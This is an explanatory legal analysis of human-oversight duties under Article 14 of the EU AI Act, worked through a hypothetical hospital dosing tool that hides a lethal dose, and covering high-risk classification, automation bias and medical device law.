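# Human Oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and Whether Removing Options in the Interface Satisfies It

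## The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Suppose a hospital uses one such system to suggest drug doses. Last year's version let doctors choose from a list that, for a patient with failing kidneys, included a dose that could have been fatal. The company that makes the system has since changed the interface so that this dose no longer appears for such patients. When a hospital manager asks how the system satisfies the rule on human oversight, the company cites this change.

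The change probably makes the tool safer, but it is less clear whether it gives anyone more oversight, because the doctor now has one fewer decision to make and may not know that the screen has left anything out. Article 14 does not bind anyone until December 2027 at the earliest, so no court or authority has enforced it yet. The answer has to come from the article's wording, which is hard to understand without the law around it, and from evidence about how clinicians work with such tools.

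### What makes a system high-risk

The Act regulates AI mainly by its use. Chapter II bans a few practices, and Chapter III, which contains Article 14, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Chapter IV sets transparency rules, such as requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Chapter V covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other products run. Most other uses of AI carry only light obligations. The maker of a system outside the high-risk class has no obligations under Article 14, no matter how little control the system's interface gives the user.

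A tool must also be an AI system, which Article 3 of the 2024 Act defines as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written solely by people. The Act therefore doesn't cover a prescribing program whose only safeguard is a pharmacist's table of maximum doses, but it does cover a model that has learned from patient records to propose a dose. The hospital's tool may well combine a learned model that proposes doses with a hand-written rule that hides some of them.

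Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the whole Act with the latest changes marked, shows two routes into the high-risk class under the amended Article 6. The first, through product safety law, covers systems that are products regulated by the EU laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices are regulated by these laws, but only some need outside assessment. The second route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. A provider can avoid classification under Annex III by showing that its system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people or to those classified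 under the product safety route.

### Providers and deployers

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that builds an AI system, or pays someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. In the dosing case, the company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the doctor is normally neither. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A doctor who is given this task is the overseer.

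A hospital can become a provider without meaning to, either by building a tool in-house and putting it into service under its own name or by making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that somebody else built. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the hospital's own IT department, rather than the company, had hidden the dangerous dose, the hospital's duties would depend on whether the company had planned for hospitals to set such limits. If it had, those duties would change little. If it had not, and if hiding doses affects whether the doctor can oversee the tool, the hospital may have taken on the provider's full duties under Article 25. How Article 14 is interpreted can therefore affect who must comply with it.

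### Articles 8 to 15 as design requirements

Chapter III, Section 2 sets out the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 8 requires these systems to comply, taking into account their intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the system's life. Article 10 governs the data for training and testing, Article 11 the technical documentation, and Article 12 the automatic logs. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the oversight measures. Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

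Nearly all of these rules concern how the provider builds and documents the system before anyone uses it. Article 14 likewise requires the provider to deliver a system that lets the doctor do certain things, including override an output and stop the system. It does not require the doctor to check each dose. Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and to monitor the system on that basis.

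The relation between Articles 9 and 14 matters most for the missing dose. Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate, and it must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Any residual risk must be acceptable. Removing a lethal dose from the screen looks like a clear example of the first step.

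Article 14(2) directs oversight at risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". On that wording, much of the purpose of oversight is to address risks that the design has failed to remove. Removing the dose from the interface could therefore be a good safety measure, even a compulsory one, without showing that the company has met Article 14. But the text also gives the company some support. Article 14(3) accepts oversight measures that the provider has built into the system, and nothing in Section 2 prevents a design feature from serving more than one article.

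### Showing compliance, and the price of failing

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment to demonstrate that it meets the Section 2 requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Biometric systems can require a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. For AI in regulated products, Article 43(3) adds the Section 2 requirements to the assessment that product law already requires, so whoever examines the product also examines human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. A later substantial modification requires a new assessment.

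The requirements are deliberately broad. According to the European Ombudsman's account of standard-making, EU product legislation since 1985 has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that recognised standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. Article 14 follows this model by requiring effective oversight without specifying how the interface should look.

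Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that shows compliance by other means has to make the case itself. Human oversight is one of the ten subjects on which the Commission has requested standards. The oversight standard is still a draft, so for now the company in the dosing case would have to argue from the Act alone.

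The Act's articles are binding, and the numbered recitals before them give the lawmakers' reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the recitals of the 2026 amendments, notes that recitals are not binding on their own, but that authorities and courts read the articles in light of them. A recital can help decide between two plausible readings of an article, but it cannot create a duty or permission that the article's text does not contain. A defence of the missing dose that relies on a recital alone is therefore weak.

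A provider whose system fails Article 14 breaches Article 16, which obliges it to meet all the Section 2 requirements. The maximum fine for breaching most provider and deployer duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the consolidated law. The higher figure applies to large companies, so the percentage sets their limit once turnover passes €500 million. The lower figure applies to small and mid-sized companies. Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, allows anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, such as a doctor who thinks a screen hides too much, to complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

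### Where Article 14 came from

Human oversight entered EU policy through voluntary guidelines. In 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which made "human agency and oversight" the first of seven requirements. Under Recital 7 of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems should take these guidelines into account.

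According to Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the Commission moved to binding law because the expert group had pointed to legal gaps, civil society organisations wanted mandatory obligations, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and a full draft in April 2021. Human oversight was already Article 14 in that draft, but the penalties were higher than in the final Act. *AI Act* (2022), a chart of the proposed fines by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for breaching Article 14.

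Negotiations took three more years. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament followed in June 2023, according to European Sources Online's chronology. The two reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024. It was published on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were set to apply later.

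### When the rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed those dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems. Those systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. The deadline for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists medical devices in this group. The recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of both the standards and the national supervisory authorities. The chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* records, but providers have no duties under Article 14 until the new dates.

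The delay did not change the substance of Article 14. The amending regulation changes Article 11 and then Article 17, with no amendments in between. The European Commission's *Article 14* page marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and it marks none in that article. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows no change either. More broadly, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advised companies that the underlying obligations remain and that the extra time is not a reason to wait.

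It is less certain how much of Article 14 will apply to a given medical product. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 for AI in regulated products if the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects. It could conclude that medical device law already covers some of what Article 14 requires, or it could place no limits on Article 14.

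Under Article 111(2), if the company sells the first unit of its dosing tool before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, unless it makes a "significant" change to the design. Recital 39 of the EU's amending regulation repeats that rule but gives no measure of what counts as significant. A company that removes a dangerous dose from the screen in 2029, purely for safety, might therefore bring its tool under Article 14 for the first time. Providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. A publicly run hospital would need to find out whether it counts as a public authority.

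## What Article 14 requires, clause by clause

Article 14 has five short paragraphs, and the company will have to check the dosing tool's interface against them whichever deadline applies. Paragraphs 1 to 3 set out the duty, its aim and the kinds of measure that can fulfil it. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, and paragraph 5 adds a rule for one type of biometric system.

### The duty, its aim and the permitted measures

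Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica, who study the article through media theory, point out that this vocabulary comes from computer science and is foreign to law. Courts will therefore have little guidance in deciding which interface tools are "appropriate". But the phrase does make the interface part of the legal duty, so a thorough manual is unlikely to satisfy paragraph 1 if the dosing screen prevents the doctor from overseeing the tool.

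The overseers must be "natural persons", so a second algorithm that checks the first may make the tool safer but cannot replace the doctor. They must also be able to oversee the system while it is in use. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), an account of work by the law professor Melanie Fink, a "human in the loop" can be an engineer at the training stage, an official who reviews individual outputs, or someone who can only press stop. The engineer acts too early to satisfy paragraph 1, which does not specify which of the other two is required.

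Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A doctor's professional freedom is not on that list, so a doctor who complains only of having fewer choices would find little support there, unless the lost choice could have protected a patient.

The paragraph covers use for the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and that misuse is by definition use outside that purpose. Suppose the company sells its dosing tool for adults only, and a doctor in a crowded emergency department uses it for a tall fourteen-year-old. If the company could reasonably have foreseen this,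 it has to design oversight for that case too, perhaps by showing the patient's age beside the dose with a note that the model has no data on minors.

Paragraph 2 gives priority to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, but it covers other risks too. A provider whose analysis finds little residual risk must still design the system so that people can oversee it, though the provider may be able to justify lighter measures.

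Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A pump that changes a dose by itself needs stronger measures than a tool that suggests a dose for a doctor to approve. The same tool may need stronger measures on a night ward with one junior doctor than in a clinic with a pharmacist nearby.

The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the provider might show the latest kidney result next to every suggested dose and also specify that a hospital pharmacist should check doses above a certain level. Either way, the provider must identify the measures before the product goes on sale and cannot leave the hospital to work out how to oversee it.

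Read alone, "either one or both" would let a provider leave every oversight measure to the hospital. Paragraphs 1 and 4 make that reading hard to defend, because they concern how the provider designs and supplies the system. A pharmacist cannot check much if the screen doesn't show the facts the check depends on.

### The five abilities in paragraph 4

The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate," to do five things. The Act gives no clinical examples, so the ones below are invented.

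Point (a) requires that overseers be able to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and monitor it so that they can notice and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The interface therefore has to show where the tool is weak and make faults visible as they occur. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide to the article, cites dashboard warnings as an example. The dosing screen would meet point (a) if it stated that the model was trained on data from few dialysis patients and flagged a kidney result that was four days old. It would fail if the link to the laboratory broke overnight and the tool filled the gap with a normal value, then displayed the suggested dose as usual, with no warning.

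That failure begins with the model's input data, which paragraph 4 doesn't mention. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) identifies this omission as a gap, since understanding a system's input can matter as much as understanding its output. A broken laboratory link probably counts as a "dysfunction" under point (a), but a provider that works through the list mechanically could miss it.

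Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier write that they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Automation bias was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and they found almost nothing in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose this bias and no other. Sterz and colleagues think point (b) looks out of place among the more technical items.

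Keeping someone aware of automation bias takes more than telling them about it once. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow ideas from efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in American courts, such as prompts in the work interface, slower decisions, and a record of past decisions that may reveal a pattern. A dosing tool could apply the last idea by showing doctors each month how often they accepted its suggestions, how long they looked at them, and which accepted doses later proved wrong. The company would fail point (b) if its only measure were a sentence about automation bias on page 60 of the manual, while the screen showed the "accept" box already ticked.

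A provider can also make overseers too distrustful. If the screen cast doubt on every dose, doctors might begin to reject good advice, which can harm patients too. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that point (b) gives providers a reason to encourage this distrust, because the article mentions excessive trust but not excessive distrust.

Under point (c), overseers must be able "to correctly interpret" the output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. An interface has to make clear what a number, colour or symbol means and what it leaves out. A tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could explain that about 30 in 100 patients with a given score developed the condition within a day. A green tick beside a drug would fail if it meant only that the software had found no interaction with the patient's other drugs, but doctors took it to mean that the dose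 was safe. Because the interpretation must be correct, providing an explanation is not enough if the intended users still regularly misread the output. A provider can check this by asking a group of them what the tick means.

Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Each of these options requires something different from the interface. A doctor who decides not to use a dosing tool needs another way to prescribe. Disregarding the tool's suggestion requires only the freedom to ignore it. Overriding it requires a field that accepts a different dose, and reversing it requires a way to cancel an order that has already gone to the pharmacy.

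The tool would meet point (d) if the doctor could enter another dose, add a brief reason and send the order at once. It would fail if every such order had to wait until the next morning for a department head's approval when the patient needed the drug that night. Smaller obstacles can matter too. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand when they doubt they can justify the change. A box for a brief reason is probably harmless and may help investigators later, but a two-page form could deter the overrides the article is meant to protect.

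Point (e) requires that the overseer be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, meaning that the halt creates no new danger. This matters most for systems that act by themselves. For example, a pump that uses a model to adjust a drug supporting a patient's blood pressure would meet point (e) if pressing stop ended the model's control, returned the pump to the last rate that a nurse had confirmed and sounded an alarm. If the button simply cut off the drug, the patient's blood pressure could collapse, so the pump would not meet point (e). For a tool that only suggests doses, closing it and returning to the ordinary order form may be enough to count as a "similar procedure".

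### The words that qualify the five abilities

The word "enabled" limits what the provider must achieve. The company has to give the doctor a real ability to notice an old kidney result, but it does not have to make sure the doctor acts on it. If the doctor ignores a plain warning despite having time to read it, the company has probably still met this requirement.

The dispute is over whether overseers must have these abilities in practice. On a narrow reading, a provider enables awareness of automation bias by supplying information about it, whether or not anyone takes it in. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to read the duty this way, and they reject it because paragraph 1 makes effectiveness the standard. They argue that the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless if nobody asks whether a measure worked. The article's structure supports them. Paragraph 4 opens with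 the words "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so the abilities exist to produce effective oversight, which a notice that hardly any user reads does not do.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets the provider adjust the abilities to the system. Sterz and colleagues conclude that not every measure in paragraph 4 has to be fully implemented in every high-risk system, and that which requirements apply also depends on the case. They used a version from before final adoption, in which the phrase continued "to the circumstances". The adopted text lacks those words, but paragraph 3 still ties oversight to risk, autonomy and context, so the difference is probably small.

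Some adjustments are easy to accept. For example, a tool that analyses one photograph of a retina and then finishes has very little operation to interrupt. It is much less clear that a provider may drop an ability its system could readily offer. In its short summary above the article, the European Commission writes that "Humans must be able to monitor, interpret, and override the system", with no qualifier in that sentence, but the summary is not legally binding. The wording of paragraph 3 is a better guide. A company that wants to offer less than the full list should be able to justify the omission by the system's risk, autonomy or context of use, rather than by ease of building.

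Proportionality also means different things in the two bodies of law that the Act combines. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that product safety law compares measurable harm with a baseline of acceptable risk, whereas fundamental rights law weighs interests to protect the individual as much as possible. A limit on doctors' choices could look proportionate by the first standard because it prevents more deaths than it causes, but it might not look proportionate to the one patient who needed an exception.

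The phrase "in any particular situation" appears only in point (d), and it makes that point stricter. The power to reject an output must exist in the individual case, so if a doctor is treating a patient on Saturday night, it is not enough that the hospital's managers can switch the tool off on Monday. The word "any" also leaves no obvious room for exceptions, such as a group of patients or hours of the day for which the doctor must accept the system's output.

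Point (d) is still subject to "as appropriate and proportionate", which governs the whole list. A provider could therefore argue that a narrow limit on overriding is proportionate where the risk is grave and exceptions are very rare. A hospital could answer that lawmakers would hardly have added "in any particular situation" if providers could exclude the situations that mattered. The hospital's argument seems stronger because it gives both phrases an effect. Under this reading, the provider could vary how an override works, for example by requiring a reason or a second signature, but could not remove the power to override. However, the article does not specify which phrase takes priority, and a court could balance them differently.

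### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests that the second person should examine the match rather than just countersign the first person's conclusion, so an interface might hide the first verdict until the second person has decided.

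The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can treat the check as disproportionate. The rule will rarely concern a doctor and clearly doesn't cover the dosing tool, but it helps in interpreting the rest of the article. It sets a minimum number of people and bars any action until they agree. Paragraph 4 sets no such minimum, so it is difficult to argue that Article 14 generally requires a second reader, or even one person's approval of each output.

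### What "effectively" means

The Act does not define "effectively", although all of paragraph 1 depends on it. Sterz and colleagues offer the most developed definition. They start from the aim in paragraph 2, which is to reduce risk, and identify four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet to do so reliably.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant change to the system or its effects. A doctor has it if a corrected dose reaches the pharmacy. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A field that accepts the doctor's dose and then silently restores the model's figure would also be a pseudo-option. An unattractive option is still a real one in their sense, so a slow or awkward override isn't necessarily a pseudo-option. But extreme time pressure can remove causal power if the doctor has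 only a fraction of a second to override.

Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation in which they have to decide. The doctor must know that the patient's kidneys are failing, that the suggested dose is dangerous and that a lower one is available. Sterz and colleagues require enough knowledge to reduce the risk, not perfect knowledge.

The other two conditions concern the overseer's state of mind. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which a doctor may lack after 26 hours awake. Boredom can also undermine it when a task is too uneventful for an ordinary person to keep paying attention. Fitting intentions means the overseer wants to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests. A hospital could undermine this by rating doctors on how quickly they clear the ward. Laux (2023) likewise warns in *Institutionalised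 distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives.

Sterz and colleagues say that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A hospital doctor who had no way to see or prevent a fatal dose was therefore not an effective overseer, and it would be unfair to blame that doctor for the death, even if the job description assigned them oversight.

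Three of the four conditions have a counterpart in paragraph 4. Sterz and colleagues match points (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control, and points (a) and (c) to epistemic access. They connect automation bias with both knowledge and self-control, because a person who has grown used to a reliable system stops checking it. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent in the article, which regulates what people can do rather than what they intend.

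This works well as a test of an overseer, but it needs some adapting to test a product, because the company selling the dosing tool does not control how long a doctor has been awake or what the hospital rewards. A fair test of the product would be whether its design allows the people who will actually use it to meet the four conditions in the working environment the provider should expect. Even then, the definition leaves open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues accept this vagueness on purpose, because effectiveness comes in degrees and different settings need different amounts, but a court would still have to decide how much is enough.

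Fink's 2026 commentary on Article 14 groups the requirements under the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and their working environment. Authority and comprehension correspond roughly to causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. Leiden University's account of the chapter treats the environment as a separate marker, which gives more prominence to matters such as time. Sterz and colleagues treat such matters as influences on their four conditions. Under either approach, an override button is not enough if the overseer has too little time or information to know when to press it.

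Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, reads Article 14 in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* as requiring that a human be able to override the output, not merely be present. Bauer points out that a regulator cannot easily observe this capability. It can observe that the hospital assigned someone and trained them, but Bauer considers such procedures a poor proxy. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the resulting choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources.

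### Disagreement over who must do what

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, called the Commission's proposal the first general and sharply worded requirement of human oversight over AI in European law, and asked what must be overseen, when, and by whom. The final text is fairly clear about timing, since oversight must be possible while the system is in use. It is harder to tell what must be overseen and by whom. "Effectively overseen" could refer to each dose, to the tool's performance across a thousand patients, or to both. Points (c) and (d) fit the single dose better, while the monitoring duty in point (a) also suits someone who watches for patterns.

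Paragraph 4 refers to people "to whom human oversight is assigned" but does not state who assigns them. Article 26 gives that task to the deployer. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article on courts that use decision-support systems, discusses users who also oversee the system and review each output before deciding whether to follow it. Many doctors would be in that position. Sterz and colleagues think these roles may conflict, because someone who needs a decision made may have reasons to neglect oversight.

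*Human oversight of AI systems*, a law-firm article from In Principle, also finds the Act clear in its broad aims but much less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI. Sterz and colleagues go further and describe paragraph 4 as "a loose collection of items" without much structural consistency. The paragraph lists a stop button, which an engineer can build quickly, alongside a proper understanding of a system's limitations, which has no obvious end point. They argue that the Act could have separated the duties of provider, deployer and overseer more clearly.

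Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises in the hospital, where workload and fatigue contribute to it. They propose reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness as far as they control the causes. They call this reading "at least possible" and also plausible. The text supports little more than that, since Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

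The same mismatch makes breaches hard to prove. A doctor who accepted one wrong dose may have relied too much on the tool, or may have made the same mistake independently. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision will rarely show bias and that repeating the situation as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to overseers and look for decisions made suspiciously fast. They would also like the future harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that providers have to keep up with the evidence and consider other biases.

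Other critics doubt that better drafting would fix the problem. ZEW's *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), a policy brief from a German economic research institute, argued that people often cannot judge the quality of an algorithm's recommendations. It asked lawmakers to acknowledge this in Article 14 and to have the suitability of human oversight tested empirically. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, accepts oversight as a necessary safeguard but finds that the Act relies on doubtful assumptions about human judgment and knowledge. Fink also warns against using human oversight as a reason to relax other safeguards. These are mainly objections to the policy and do not release anyone from the article as adopted, but they make it harder for a provider to argue that a doctor's mere presence makes oversight effective.

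A hospital that meets Article 14 may still be exposed under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice treated a score as an automated decision because the lender's final decision depended decisively on it, even though a person formally made that decision. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can still count as automated when the provider and deployer have both complied with the AI Act. Article 14 concerns whether the doctor could have departed from the system's output, whereas the Court looked at what actually determined the result.

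Official guidance has not settled any of this. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox concludes from them that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the Act already requires human oversight for systems in that class. The Commission also planned to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves in 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but it does not appear to have published them by early December. They would not bind the courts, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, as the Commission acknowledges in its draft.

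## Which healthcare AI systems are covered and who oversees them

The company behind the dosing tool must satisfy Article 14 only if the tool is high-risk, which it almost certainly is. Most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, which makes it high-risk under Article 6(1). Annex III adds a smaller group, including systems that rank patients in an emergency department or decide who is eligible for public healthcare. Much other hospital software is not high-risk under either provision, even if it runs on the same kind of model.

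### Medical devices and Rule 11

Under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses, even though it never acts on the body. The court was applying the directive that the MDR later replaced, but its reasoning closely fits a dosing tool.

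A device's risk class determines whether it needs outside assessment. The MDR has four classes, from I (the lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 in Annex VIII puts software in Class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in Class I.

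Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that every device needs a notified body except Class I devices that are neither sterile nor used for measuring. Rule 11 leaves little diagnostic or treatment software in Class I, so nearly all of it is high-risk. Taylor Wessing also concludes that "the vast majority" of AI-enabled devices are high-risk.

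Lawyers disagree about whether the few AI devices that remain in Class I are high-risk. Taylor Wessing thinks some may not be, and *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, puts simple self-certified devices outside the high-risk class. Osborne Clarke argues that manufacturers cannot use self-certification to escape that class. The first view fits Article 6(1) better, because nobody outside the company assesses a self-certified device. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat self-assessment as equivalent to outside assessment only where product law requires the manufacturer to follow harmonised standards, and Osborne Clarke itself notes that the MDR has no such requirement.

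The gap may be larger for tools that hospitals build themselves. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets hospitals make devices for their own use without a notified body if they meet conditions such as showing that no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. On a literal reading, a dosing tool built this way falls outside Article 6(1) of the AI Act because it needs no outside assessment. The hospital would then have no duties under Article 14, although its tool could harm patients just as easily as a commercial one.

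Article 6(1) also covers safety components of regulated products. Suppose a company sells one model that suggests doses and a separate model that hides the dangerous ones. Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger people's health. The European Commission counts preventing physical harm as a safety function, so the second model would probably be high-risk because it removes options, provided it is part of a device that a notified body must assess. Taylor Wessing reports that the 2026 amendments excluded functions such as user assistance and convenience from the definition unless their failure would endanger health. The exclusion would not apply to the second model, because its failure could let a lethal dose through.

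A high-risk medical device must comply with both the AI Act and device law. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which both bring together national authorities, treat the two laws as complementary in their joint guidance of June 2025 (MDCG 2025-6). *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026), a journal article, takes the same view of the Act and the MDR. The company therefore has to satisfy Article 14 as well as the MDR, which has no article listing what an overseer must be able to do.

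### Emergency care and public healthcare under Annex III

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or triages emergency patients, which means deciding who needs care first. The European Commission's examples include a system that listens to an emergency call and helps the call-taker judge how severe the situation is, and a chatbot that assesses the urgency of a mental health crisis. Software that only transcribes a caller's words and picks out keywords is not covered, because it does not evaluate or classify the call.

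Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. According to the European Commission, a system that sends invitations for breast cancer screening is high-risk if it also checks whether each person is eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. The Commission also classes a system that divides limited home-care hours among older people as high-risk, because it affects who gets care.

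The Act does not define "public authority", so the European Commission relies on the Court of Justice's *Fish Legal* judgment. That judgment covers bodies that the state sets up under public law and only the state can dissolve, and bodies with special powers to provide public services. Many state-run hospitals would probably meet this test. A private hospital could still come under point 5(a) if it decided on eligibility on behalf of a public authority.

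Annex III can also cover clinical tools in less obvious ways. Osborne Clarke cites the Commission's example of a system that analyses how patients walk and sorts them into early or advanced stages of disease. The Commission treats this as biometric categorisation, which is high-risk, and Osborne Clarke thinks tools that use heart or brain signals to sort patients need the same scrutiny. Point 5(c) of Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

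Giving a doctor the final say doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. Human review matters only when a provider claims the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, and only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. For example, software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits is exempt if the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Article 6(1) has no such exemption, so the dosing company could not claim one, however much freedom its interface gave the doctor.

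The consultation on these draft guidelines ended on 23 July 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that classifies its system differently should record its reasons.

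### Five hospital systems

A **radiology reader** that looks for bleeding in head scans is high-risk. It is a medical device because it supports a diagnosis, and Rule 11 puts it in at least Class IIa. Its class is probably higher, because a patient can die if doctors miss a bleed.

The **dosing tool** is high-risk for much the same reason, because it informs treatment and a wrong dose can be fatal. Hiding the dangerous doses might make serious harm less likely, but the tool would still inform treatment decisions, so it would stay in at least Class IIa and remain high-risk.

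**Emergency triage** software is high-risk too, but the provision that makes it so depends on what the software does. The European Commission puts a system that ranks patients in an emergency department without any clinical assessment under Annex III. If the software also assesses each patient's condition, it is probably a medical device and comes under Article 6(1). Osborne Clarke believes that both provisions then apply. The Commission's wording is less clear. It says such devices are "also" high-risk under Article 6(1), but then turns to Annex III for cases where Article 6(1) does not apply. The difference affects the deadline, which is eight months earlier under Annex III.

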